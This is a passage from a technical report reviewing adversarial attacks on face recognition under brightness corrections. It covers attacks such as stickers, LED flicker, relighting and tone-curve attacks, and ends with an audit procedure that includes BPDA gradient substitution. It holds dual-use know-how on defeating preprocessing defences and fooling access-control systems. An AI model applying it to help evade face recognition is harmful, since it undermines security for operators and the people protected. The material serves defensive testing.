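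MobileFace, one of the four networks in the main experiments, was an exception to the overall weakening of attacks. An attack that concentrates its changes on selected pixels lowered MobileFace's similarity scores by an additional 0.14 to 0.24 after alignment, depending on the set of photographs. Adjusting for the high scores that MobileFace gives to any two whole photographs removed about half of this additional drop, so part of it comes from how the network scores pictures.

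An attack can also succeed more often after preprocessing because the attacker planned for it. TIP-IM calculated its perturbation on aligned faces, and it succeeded on 42.9% of aligned photographs but only 17.8% of whole ones. Scoring whole photographs therefore understated the attack's strength.

These experiments didn't change brightness. A correction applied before detection could amplify a perturbation and so move the landmarks further, though this is untested. Repeating the attack with landmarks from the clean picture would show how much of its success comes from misalignment.

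### Errors added by a learned enhancer

A learned enhancer can turn a small change in its input into a much larger change in its output. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in networks that the team trained to remove adversarial noise, using other researchers' methods. On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures differed from the originals by 7.51 on average before one of these networks processed them and by 18.68 afterwards, about two and a half times as much.

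The paper gives no unit, but 7.51 fits an average change per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, since the attacker's budget was 8. Some of the 18.68 may come from changes the network makes to any picture, attacked or not. Comparing the processed attacked picture with the processed clean picture would remove that part.

The attacks in this experiment were designed with knowledge of the defences, so the figures show how much error such a network can add, but not that an attack designed without that knowledge would cause it. The same defences had performed well against attacks of the second kind, which they were designed to stop.

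Newer work on image denoising supports the concern. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) measured how gradient-based perturbations affect denoising networks. As the perturbations grew, output errors rose much faster in two established networks, Restormer and DnCNN, than in a contractive network, which is built so that two outputs are never further apart than their inputs.

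A low-light enhancer cannot be contractive everywhere, because it has to enlarge differences in shadows to make them visible. In the earlier example, an enhancer that divided a dark pixel by an estimated light of 0.20 had a gain of 5. A designer could cap the gain, much as CLAHE does, but the enhancer would then brighten the darkest areas less.

An attacker may be able to choose what the error looks like. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an aware attack designed to make a network insert a specific detail that is absent from the patient's scan. According to the paper, earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about how vulnerable such networks are. An enhancer that reconstructs faces might add or remove a mark in the same way, but medical scans are only indirect evidence for this.

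If an enhancer divides the picture by an estimate of the light, a tester can separate errors in that estimate from the ordinary amplification caused by the division. The tester saves the estimate from the clean picture and divides the attacked picture by it. If the enhancer's normal output fools the recognition network but this result doesn't, the attack works by changing the light estimate. Other enhancers need a less precise check, which compares how much the attack changes the output with how much it changes the input.

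### Joint adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues measured how the added errors affect classification by placing three learned defences (APE-G, HGD and NRP) in front of a network that had already been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked pictures. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under aware PGD attacks with a budget of 8 levels. JATP is their own method, joint adversarial training of the preprocessing network.

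| Preprocessing | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| JATP, classifier trained too | 82.5% | 43.9% |

All three existing defences made the system easier to attack, although clean accuracy hardly changed. A clean test would have missed the problem completely.

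Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. The defences had been trained only on attacks that targeted the classifier, and this training had not prepared them for attacks on the preprocessing network itself. Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the complete system reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

JATP addresses both causes by repeating these steps:

1. Calculate a perturbation for the complete system that changes the classifier's internal response as much as possible.
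2. Process the attacked picture and measure how far it lies from the clean original.
3. Measure the classifier's error on the processed picture, and how far its internal response differs from the response to the processed clean picture.
4. Adjust the preprocessing network to reduce a weighted sum of these quantities, leaving the classifier unchanged.

When Zhou and colleagues left out the comparison with the clean original, the preprocessing network worked less well with other classifiers. Leaving out either measure in step 3 made the network considerably easier to attack.

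JATP mainly repairs the damage that preprocessing caused. Its result of 41.7% is slightly below the 43.3% that the classifier achieved alone, and training both networks together raised it only to 43.9%. The pattern was similar for classifiers trained in other ways. These results support joint training as a way to make an enhancer safer if a system needs one, but they give little reason to add an enhancer for security.

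Using the method for low-light faces would require two changes to the training. Zhou and colleagues train the output to match the clean input, but a low-light enhancer should produce a brighter picture, so the target would have to be a well-lit picture of the same face. The training would also have to penalize changes in the embedding instead of errors in a class label.

Zhang and colleagues took a related approach, described earlier, of training on simulated sensor noise. They report that this made their low-light enhancer more robust on real dark pictures, so it may amplify ordinary noise less, but they did not train it on adversarial perturbations.

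### Training on corrected pictures

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) showed that changing the brightness of a whole set of pictures can change how well networks trained on it resist attacks. The argument starts with an invertible change, one that can be undone exactly. A classifier for the changed pictures can undo the change and then give the same answers as any classifier for the originals, so the lowest possible error on clean pictures stays the same.

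A correction can change the error under attack because the attacker's budget then applies to different pictures. In Ding's example, each of a picture's d pixels takes a random brightness from 0 to 1, and the correct label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. A classifier that checks this pixel makes no errors on clean pictures. An attacker with a budget of ε can fool it only if the pixel is within ε of 0.5. This is true for a fraction 2ε of the pictures, or about 6% for a budget of 8 levels.

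Now suppose an invertible change rearranges the pictures so that the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. The best classifier still makes no clean errors. But the average of many random pixels is almost always very close to 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by ε by changing every pixel by ε. The error under attack is now at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so with an attack budget of 8 levels, the classifier that is best on clean pictures is wrong at least 91% of the time under attack. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be wrong only half the time under attack, but it would be useless.

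Ding's argument depends on the attacker altering the picture after the invertible transformation. In most face systems with a correction step, the attacker alters the picture before that step. In that case, a classifier that first undoes the correction would make the same errors under attack as one without a correction step. An invertible correction therefore need not make a system more vulnerable, although a real network may not learn to undo it. The argument applies more directly when an attacker uploads a finished file to a system whose network was trained on camera-corrected pictures.

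### The CIFAR-10 gamma experiment

Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with γ set to 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and trained new networks on each. Clean accuracy was almost the same for every γ after ordinary training, but after adversarial training both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack varied widely. The paper shows the gamma results in a graph, but its tables list figures for the unchanged pictures (γ = 1), where adversarial training gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 43.2% accuracy under attack.

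The paper gives exact figures for a second tone curve, which moves pixels towards or away from medium grey:

g(x) = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The curve leaves the picture unchanged at p = 2. A smaller p reduces the contrast around medium grey, and a larger p pushes pixels towards black and white. The attacks had a budget of 8 levels, applied after the curve.

| Setting | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
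|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| p = 2, unchanged | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Only black and white values | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The contrast between pixels, relative to the attack budget, may explain part of this. Two pixels at 0.4 and 0.6 are 51 levels apart in the original picture, 10 levels apart with p = 1 and 114 levels apart with p = 4. An attack of 8 levels is nearly as large as the difference with p = 1, but much smaller than the difference with p = 4.

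Ding and colleagues tested two explanations and found neither sufficient. The first was that clipping restricts the attacker in high-contrast pictures, which have many pixels near black or white, but letting the attack go beyond the valid pixel range hardly changed the results. The second was the distance between classes. Greater distance generally went with greater robustness, but sets of handwritten digits with equal distances still differed in robustness.

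Every network in these experiments was trained and tested on the same kind of image. The results therefore show the effect of training with a correction, and provide little evidence about adding one in front of a network that has already been trained. They are a reason to repeat security tests whenever a supplier retrains a face recognition network with a different correction. The size of the effect may differ for faces, because face recognition networks are usually trained on far more images, and Ding's CIFAR-10 networks became more robust as the training set grew.

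### Moderate and excessive contrast

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested half, normal and double contrast on five image datasets, again training a new network for each setting. They used FGSM, PGD and two other attacks, with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels, and tested two defences, JPEG compression and total variation minimization.

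Higher contrast usually improved accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits without a defence, halving the contrast lowered accuracy by about 7 to 8 percentage points at an attack budget of 2 levels. Under FGSM with a budget of 16 levels, the drop was 33 points. At best, adjusting the contrast improved the result of JPEG compression by more than 50%.

On CIFAR-10, doubling the contrast gave worse results than normal contrast in several tests with a budget of 16 levels, including PGD against JPEG compression. Pan and Zufelt suggest that too much contrast destroys features the network needs. On ImageNet, higher contrast consistently helped total variation minimization, but normal contrast did worst with JPEG compression under PGD. The best setting therefore depended on the defence as well as the pictures.

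The attacks seem to have come after the contrast change, as in Ding's experiments, which limits how far the results apply to face systems. If a cheek and an eyebrow differ by 40 levels, doubling the contrast makes the difference 80, and an attack of 8 levels added afterwards is a tenth of the difference instead of a fifth. But if the attack is added first, doubling the contrast also doubles the attack to 16 levels, which is still a fifth of the difference. A face system that raises contrast after receiving the picture would therefore get little of the benefit that Pan and Zufelt measured, and could still lose detail to clipping.

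## Attacks that allow for brightness changes or imitate them

An attacker who doesn't know which correction a system applies can still prepare for brightness changes in general. Inderjeet Singh and three colleagues at NEC tried this in *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*. They wanted attacks suitable for assessing real systems, because testing with an attack that brightness changes easily spoil makes a system look safer than it is.

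Singh's team expected both software and physical conditions to change an image's brightness. They noted that face recognition systems enhance images to improve performance, and cited exposure fusion and a low-light method as examples. For printed attacks, they also listed the printer, the printed surface, the lighting and the camera as sources of brightness change.

### Random brightness changes in the attack

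One attack based on projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several copies of the picture at each step. It gives each copy a random overall brightness and a randomly placed rectangle with a different brightness, then uses the combined gradient of all the copies to update the perturbation. The brightness changes grow as the attack improves, because large changes early on can make the gradient vary too much for PGD to find a strong perturbation.

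The team calls these changes non-linear because they differ between areas of the picture. Within each area, however, the calculation only multiplies brightness by a constant. To brighten a pixel from 0.16 to 0.4, it multiplies by 2.5, so the gain is also 2.5. Gamma correction with γ = 0.5 brightens the pixel equally, but with a gain of only 1.25. In general, the gain of gamma correction is

g′(x) = γ · g(x)/x

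where g(x)/x is the factor by which the pixel gets brighter. Random scaling can therefore prepare an attack for the brightness that gamma correction produces, but not for the same gain.

### Results on faces

The team attacked four face recognition networks, each about 99% accurate on clean test pictures. The attacks changed an eyeglass-shaped area, a sticker or the whole face, with changes to the whole face limited to 4 levels. The comparison included ordinary PGD and an earlier method that randomly scales the whole picture's brightness.

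The table shows white-box success rates under random brightness changes, averaged over the four networks.

| Attack | Ordinary PGD | Whole-picture scaling | Uneven scaling | Uneven scaling, gradually increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, impersonation | 38.3% | 44.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Eyeglasses, dodging | 53.3% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Sticker, impersonation | 50.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 72.5% |
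| Sticker, dodging | 45.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Whole face, impersonation | 27.3% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Whole face, dodging | 36.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 60.0% |

Preparing for uneven brightness clearly helped, but none of the target systems ran an enhancement algorithm. The team simulated brightness changes by applying random scaling 100 times to each attacked picture, the same kind of scaling it had designed the attack to handle. This favours the new method, so its advantage might be smaller against gamma correction or CLAHE.

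The benefit was also smaller when the attacker had to work from a different network. For perturbations over the whole face, gradual uneven scaling raised average impersonation success from 16.0% to 26.8%, and dodging success from 21.8% to 29.3%. Impersonation success with a sticker rose only from 12.3% to 13.8%.

For a physical test, the team printed pictures with the eyeglass attack at nine brightness levels and photographed them from several angles. The new method's mean success rate was 39.96% higher than ordinary PGD's and 24.67% higher than whole-picture scaling's. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so these figures could be relative improvements or percentage points.

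The team also tried JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and median filtering as defences, and did not find enough evidence that the new attacks worked better against these defences. Preparing an attack for brightness changes may therefore not help it much against other preprocessing.

### Averaging over many transformations

Singh's method is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), in which an attacker looks for one perturbation that works well on average across many possible changes to the picture. If the changes are t₁ to tₙ, the attacker tries to increase

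(1/n) · [L(t₁(x + δ)) + … + L(tₙ(x + δ))]

where L measures the attacker's success, as before. For tone curves, the gradient at each pixel is the average of the gain times the network's response over all the curves considered.

An average can be high even when one case fails completely. In the earlier three-pixel example, the network's response to the dark pixel was 0.8 without correction and −0.8 after gamma correction with γ = 0.5. Suppose the attacker considers both cases equally likely and raises the medium and bright pixels by ε in either one.

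| Change to the dark pixel | Effect on the score without correction | Effect with γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by ε | 1.5ε | −1.39ε | 0.06ε |
| Lower by ε | −0.1ε | 2.61ε | 1.26ε |
| Leave unchanged | 0.7ε | 0.61ε | 0.66ε |

Lowering the dark pixel gives a higher average than leaving it alone, but that attack fails without correction. Leaving the pixel alone works with or without correction. A tester should therefore report success separately for each correction setting.

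*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares an attack that averages over image transformations with one that gives more weight to the transformations that are hardest to overcome. In the experiment, which used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of about 8 levels, each perturbation had to work on six versions of a picture: the original, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a crop, a version with altered brightness and a gamma-corrected version.

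Gamma correction gave almost no protection. With averaging, the four classifiers correctly classified 5.5% to 10.8% of the attacked originals and 5.8% to 10.7% of the gamma-corrected versions. For each classifier, the two figures differed by about half a percentage point or less. Horizontal flips gave more protection, with accuracy of 11.6% to 21.9%.

Giving more weight to the hard cases, instead of averaging, raised the share of pictures on which the attack worked in all six versions from 55.9–72.2% to 60.0–77.4%, depending on the classifier. These results are not from faces, and a stronger gamma curve might have more effect, but they show that an attacker can allow for gamma correction without giving up much.

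### Stickers under different lighting

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), Zheng, Fan and colleagues tested averaging with printed stickers on real faces. Ten volunteers wore 13 × 5.8 cm stickers on their foreheads, and an ArcFace network compared their pictures. The attack calculation simulated colour changes from printing and photography, as well as bending, small shifts and different camera angles.

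In normal light, the stickers lowered the average similarity between two pictures of the same person from 0.92 to 0.31. They raised the average similarity to another volunteer from 0.09 to 0.30. The study reports similarities instead of success rates, and whether these changes would alter a system's decisions depends on its threshold.

The team then tested two versions of the sticker in dark, normal and bright light, with three people for dodging and three pairs for impersonation. They designed the basic version for only one lighting condition and a neutral expression, and the full version also for changes in brightness, contrast and facial expression. The table shows average similarities, where lower is better for dodging and higher is better for impersonation.

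| Light | Dodging: no sticker | Basic sticker | Full sticker | Impersonation: no sticker | Basic sticker | Full sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bright | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The full version did better in every light, but preparing for brightness changes may not be the main reason. Its advantage was about the same in the dark as in normal light, which the basic version was already prepared for. Preparing for different facial expressions could explain much of the improvement. The camera's automatic exposure may also have evened out some of the lighting differences.

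Similarity scores varied much more between experiments than between lighting conditions. In normal light, the basic sticker lowered the scores of the three people in the dodging test to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 in the main experiment, but their scores in the lighting experiment were 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50. A tester who puts on a sticker once and tries two brightness settings could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the correction.

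### A perturbation made for one camera

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that an attack can work with one camera's image signal processor (ISP) and fail with another, even with the same classifier. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four ISPs: two camera chips and two simple software versions. One software version only reconstructed colour from the sensor readings, and the other also smoothed the picture.

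The team displayed each picture on a monitor, photographed it and added the perturbation to the raw sensor file. Unlike wearing a sticker or uploading a finished picture, this requires access between the sensor and the ISP. The hardware chips' internal processing was unknown, so the team obtained gradients by training neural networks to imitate the chips' output. Keeping an ISP's design secret therefore doesn't prevent an aware attack if the attacker can run pictures through it.

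The ordinary attack was designed only to fool the classifier on images processed by one image signal processor (ISP). The camera-specific version was also meant to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged with the other ISPs.

| ISP the attack was made for | Ordinary attack: success with that ISP | Errors with the other ISPs | Camera-specific attack: success with that ISP | Errors with the other ISPs |
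|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Colour reconstruction and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Colour reconstruction only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

Even the ordinary attacks usually became much weaker with a different ISP. The raw-image defence described earlier relies on the same sensitivity. But these ISPs differ in more than brightness processing, so the results cannot show how much of the weakening comes from tone mapping. In one example, the ARM chip suppressed the perturbation in a black area, although a brightening tone curve alone would have amplified it there.

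The team also made attacks for one camera lens that succeeded about 90% of the time with that lens but caused errors less than 10% of the time with another. All of these experiments used general photographs, but they give operators of face recognition systems a reason to repeat a test when they change the camera, even if the recognition software stays the same.

### Relighting a face

Some attacks use the brightness change itself as the perturbation. In its review of brightness attacks, *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jain, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial relighting, which was designed for face recognition and uses a physical model of light to generate natural-looking lighting that misleads a network. The result can resemble an ordinary picture taken under a different lamp, so the usual budget of 8 levels is a poor measure of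 how noticeable the change is.

Gamma correction should reduce such a lighting change but not remove it, as with the side-lit cheeks. Retinex should remove most soft shading, but it would leave halos at the edge of a sharp shadow. It also cannot restore skin that the camera recorded as black. An attacker who knew about the correction could use sharp shadows, so a test with only soft side lighting could overstate the protection.

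### Tone curves calculated to mislead

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used a tone curve as the attack in *ALA*. Their Adversarial Lightness Attack separates a picture's lightness from its colour and calculates a curve with 64 straight segments for the lightness. The curve may fall in places, so an area that was lighter than another can become the darker of the two.

On 3,000 ImageNet pictures, a curve that always rose fooled a ResNet50 classifier 84.3% of the time. Allowing the curve to fall raised this to 94.2%. Keeping the always-rising curve within the picture's original range of lightness, which makes the result look more natural, reduced its success rate to 73.7%. The finished method combined a curve that could fall with other improvements and reached 97.5%.

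Global histogram equalization should undo the rising curve almost completely, because the curve keeps the pixels in the same order of lightness. This requires that equalization act on the same lightness channel as the curve and that rounding not merge many levels. Equalization cannot undo a curve that falls, because such a curve changes the order of the pixels.

A fixed gamma correction should offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it. Gamma correction is reversible, so the attacker can choose almost any picture for the network to receive and work out the input that produces it. Rounding and the need for the input to look natural could still limit the attacker's options.

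These results also matter for corrections that adapt their tone curve to the image, because an attacker who can influence the curve could make the correction itself produce a misleading one. A fixed curve doesn't have this weakness, and neither does one whose settings barely change under attack, such as the curve from the adaptive gamma correction calculated earlier.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the attack with real lighting by adjusting the lights around 50 objects to imitate the calculated pictures. The new photographs fooled the classifier in 80% of cases. None of the objects were faces, and people move more in front of a camera than objects do.

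### Attacks that look like enhancement

EdgeFool imitates a filter that sharpens detail, and FilterFool imitates several common adjustments, including gamma correction and the logarithmic curve. Huang and colleagues compared both with ALA using the same 3,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers.

| Attack | What the change imitates | Success against the attacked network | Success against a different network |
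|---|---|---|---|
| ALA | Different lighting | 96.2–99.1% | 19–45% |
| EdgeFool | Sharper detail | 98.5–99.4% | 20–34% |
| FilterFool | Common image corrections | 100% | 23–44% |

An auditor therefore can't assume that a picture that looks merely enhanced is harmless. The attacks succeed less often against other networks, which suggests that each one still depends heavily on the network it was made for.

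Local contrast normalization should reduce EdgeFool's effect where the attack strengthens all the detail in an area. In the earlier cheek example, the attack made the skin texture about two and a half times as strong before normalization, but only a quarter stronger after it. An attack that strengthens some details and weakens others would keep more of its pattern. Huang and colleagues did not test corrections as defences, so this is only a calculation.

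### Flickering LED light

In *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used an LED lamp that flickers too quickly for people to notice. Many camera sensors record a picture row by row, so some rows receive more light than others, and the face in the picture has light and dark stripes. Slower flicker makes the stripes wider.

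The team photographed three volunteers with a phone. With a flicker period of 1,000 to 2,000 microseconds, the face detectors MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every face, and Dlib missed 93% to 98%. Narrower stripes let the detectors find the face but interfered with recognition. At a period of 800 microseconds, FaceNet and ArcFace matched different people in every test. Dlib did so in every test with the camera 18 cm from the face and in about 90% at 23 and 28 cm.

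The paper calls this second attack "dodging", but by this report's definitions it causes false acceptance. Both people in each pair were under the flickering light, so the attacker would also have to control the lamp when the legitimate user enrols. The experiment did not compare a striped probe with a normally lit gallery picture, which is the more likely situation in access control.

Stripes can lower a classifier's accuracy much more than smooth shading. Jain and colleagues tested fixed brightness patterns on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Smooth shading that darkened one corner by up to 140 levels lowered accuracy by 7% to 15% of its original value, while horizontal or vertical stripes lowered it by 51% to 66%. The stripes also had more contrast, because they brightened some bands and darkened others. Training one classifier, VGG16, on similar patterns restored its accuracy on striped pictures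 to about 95% of the original value.

Fang and colleagues tested a filter against repeating patterns, but not brightness correction. The filter stopped only 13% to 52% of the attacks on recognition. It helped the face detectors when the stripes were narrower, but none of the three detectors found any faces after filtering when the flicker period was 1,800 microseconds or more.

Gamma correction would reduce the brightness ratio between light and dark stripes, as with relighting. Retinex should even out the middle of wide stripes but keep their edges, and it would mostly preserve stripes narrower than its blur. The filter in the Tan and Triggs chain would also keep the edges, and it would best preserve stripes that repeat about every 6.5 pixels.

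None of these corrections can recover rows that received no light. Fang's team set the phone's exposure to 1/4000 of a second, or 250 microseconds. The lamp was off for half of each cycle, at least 300 microseconds at the periods tested, so some rows were exposed only while it was off. Other light in the room would make those rows less dark, but the team reports that the attack still worked with window light and another lamp.

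A longer exposure should weaken the stripes far more than a tone curve can. At 1/100 of a second, each row would collect light over 12.5 cycles of an 800-microsecond flicker, and the brightest rows would receive only about 8% more light than the darkest. Anyone testing this attack should therefore record the camera's exposure time along with its correction settings.

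## How to test a face system with its corrections in place

To test a correction step, a tester compares two complete systems, one with the correction and one without, and attacks each with full knowledge of how it works. The steps, in order, are:

1. Record every correction and its parameters.
2. Set the decision threshold again with the correction on.
3. Measure errors on clean pictures.
4. Run unaware attacks.
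5. Run aware attacks.
6. Run attacks that see only the system's answers.
7. Repeat the test at several lighting levels.
8. Report dodging and impersonation separately, with the uncertainty of each.

### An invented audit

Stopping after step 4 can lead to the wrong conclusion. In this invented example, an auditor uses PGD to attack 400 impostor pairs, and the system accepts 240 of them, or 60%, without a correction. The auditor then switches on CLAHE and submits the same attacked pictures, and the system accepts only 140, or 35%. When the auditor recalculates the perturbations with CLAHE included, the system accepts 288, or 72%.

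CLAHE made the system easier to attack. When the attacker knew the whole system, attack success rose by 12 percentage points, from 60% without CLAHE to 72% with it. The 35% success rate with CLAHE came from an attacker who didn't know the whole system, so the 25-point drop from 60% doesn't show that CLAHE protects the system. An operator who saw only the 60% and 35% figures would have installed CLAHE for security.

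If the aware attack had succeeded on 50% of pairs, CLAHE's real benefit would have been 10 points. A result of 30% would be a reason to suspect a flaw in the attack, because an aware attacker can always use the unaware perturbations, which work on 35%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it. If 20 of the pairs that resisted the aware attack fell to the unaware one, the auditor should report 308 successes, or 77%.

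### Recording the corrections

The record should let another tester reproduce the same pixels. For gamma correction, it should include the formula as well as the exponent, since x^γ and x^(1/γ) have opposite effects. For a logarithmic curve, it should include the brightness scale, and for CLAHE, the clip limit, number of tiles, picture size and software version. If a correction adapts to the picture, the record should include the rule that sets its parameters and the range of values they can take.

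The tester should also note whether each correction acts on the frame or the crop, which colour channels it changes, where the software rounds to 8 bits, and whether gallery pictures get the same correction. The record should include the camera's model, firmware, exposure time and any automatic modes.

Settings files can be wrong, so the tester should measure what the software does. For a fixed tone curve, the tester can feed in a grey ramp with every level from 0 to 255 and save the output before pixel scaling. The differences between neighbouring output levels are the gains. A ramp would change the curve of an adaptive correction, so for that the tester should use a real face image, change one pixel by 8 levels, then a whole area by the same amount, and compare the outputs.

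### The threshold and the clean errors

A correction shifts the scores of genuine and impostor pairs, so each version of the system needs its own threshold. The tester fixes the false acceptance rate, for example at 0.1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of clean impostor pairs reach. With 10,000 pairs, that is the tenth-highest score. The people in these pairs should not appear in the rest of the test.

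If the operator plans to switch on the correction but keep the old threshold, the tester should add that combination as a third version. The tests in Mahmoudifar's thesis covered only this case, so their figures combine the correction's effect on the attack with the shift in scores.

Error rates on unattacked images show whether the correction helps or hurts ordinary recognition. If it raises the false rejection rate from 4% to 6% at the same false acceptance rate, it has made recognition worse.

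Clean errors also affect which pairs are attacked, because researchers usually attack only pairs that the system judges correctly. Suppose a correction makes the system misjudge the 30 most difficult pairs even without an attack. Those pairs drop out of the attack test, so the correction appears to make the system more secure. The tester can avoid this by attacking only pairs that the system judges correctly both with and without the correction, and by reporting the pairs left out.

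### Unaware attacks and the CVPR 2018 defences

For the unaware attack, the tester calculates perturbations on the supplier's network without the correction, saves the perturbed pictures as 8-bit files and submits them to both versions. The tester uses budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels to measure how the effect changes with attack strength.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed how little such a test can prove. They re-examined two defences from CVPR, a large computer vision conference, that process a picture before an ImageNet classifier sees it:

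- Pixel Deflection randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones, then removes the noise that this creates.
- HGD uses a trained network to remove perturbations. It is the same defence that made a CIFAR-10 classifier easier to attack in the joint training experiments.

With a budget of 4 levels, stricter than in the original papers, aware attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for both HGD and Pixel Deflection. Against HGD, Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the complete system and got the wrong label they had chosen every time. Pixel Deflection is random and has no usable gradient, so they used the gradient approximation described below. This attack succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that a picture got the chosen label in 9 runs out of 10.

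The HGD paper claimed protection only against "oblivious" attackers, who don't know that a defence exists. Athalye and Carlini reply that such security "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Their objection is a little too strong for face recognition, where some people alter their own photographs with ready-made tools and know nothing about the system that will process them. The figure for unaware attackers applies to that situation, but it can't support a claim that a correction makes access control secure.

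The same weakness appears in face recognition. *RADAP* (2023), a study of attacks that place a visible patch on a face, found that JPEG compression gave little protection once the attacker accounted for it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small study designed for students to reproduce, still treats simple preprocessing as only a partial remedy.

### Why rounding and equalization break the gradient

To run an aware PGD attack, the tester must calculate how the score changes with each pixel of the original picture. For gamma correction and the logarithmic curve, the tester can differentiate the formula. Rounding has no useful slope because its graph is a staircase, with a slope of zero on every step and an undefined slope at every jump.

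If the software passes that zero gradient to PGD, the gradient's sign is also zero, so PGD leaves every pixel unchanged. The attack then fails on every picture, and a careless tester would wrongly report that the system is perfectly secure.

Histogram equalization has the same problem, because the software counts pixels at whole brightness levels and looks up the output in a table. Some software does return a gradient, but it is misleading. Kornia's CLAHE code, as described earlier, leaves out the gain and keeps only the pixel's effect on the histogram. When a pixel becomes brighter than others, their ranks fall, so the remaining gradient can point the attack in the wrong direction.

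### Substituting a smooth approximation

Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A neural network calculation has a forward pass, which computes the score, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. BPDA runs the real correction g in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function h in the backward pass:

gradient for the attack = (slope of h at x) × (network's gradient at g(x))

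The simplest substitute is the identity, h(x) = x, whose slope is 1 everywhere. It was enough to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. For the random defences that Guo and colleagues tested, the attack also averaged over the randomness. With the strongest of these defences in place, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation they considered.

The real correction has to stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the network's gradient is computed on an image that the network never receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely.

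An attacker can use the identity in place of a tone curve's gradient even if the correction is strong. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive gain doesn't change the sign, so the attacker doesn't need to know the gain.

BPDA can fail on a local correction if it uses the identity to approximate the correction's gradient. This approximation assumes that the correction's output stays close to its input. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) designs preprocessing to violate that assumption, but a correction can also violate it by accident. For example, if a correction subtracts the average of three neighbouring pixels from each of them, and the network gives the results weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the true gradients for the original pixels are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The identity gives 0.8, 0.5 and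 0.2 instead, so an attack that uses it changes the third pixel in the wrong direction.

| Substitute in the backward pass | Gradient | Attack | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Raise all three pixels | 0 |
| The correction's own slope | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | Raise the first, lower the third | 0.6ε |

Raising all three pixels also raises their average, and the correction removes the whole attack. A tester who used the identity here would conclude that the correction stops the attack completely.

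For equalization, the tester can replace the hard count of darker pixels with a soft one:

h(xᵢ) = (1/N) · Σⱼ S((xᵢ − xⱼ)/b), with S(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

N is the number of pixels, and b controls how gradually each pixel enters the count. The real gain in the cheek tile from the CLAHE example was about 26. Setting b to one brightness level gives that tile a slope of about 25 in the middle of the range and 16 at either end. The formula also includes each pixel's effect on the ranks of the others. For CLAHE, the tester applies the formula to each tile, then adds the clip limit and the blending.

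*advertorch v0.1* (2019), an attack toolbox, includes a wrapper that keeps a preprocessing step in the forward pass and lets the tester supply either a substitute function or its slope for the backward pass. If no formula for the step is available, as with a camera chip, the tester can train a network to imitate it, as Phan and colleagues did.

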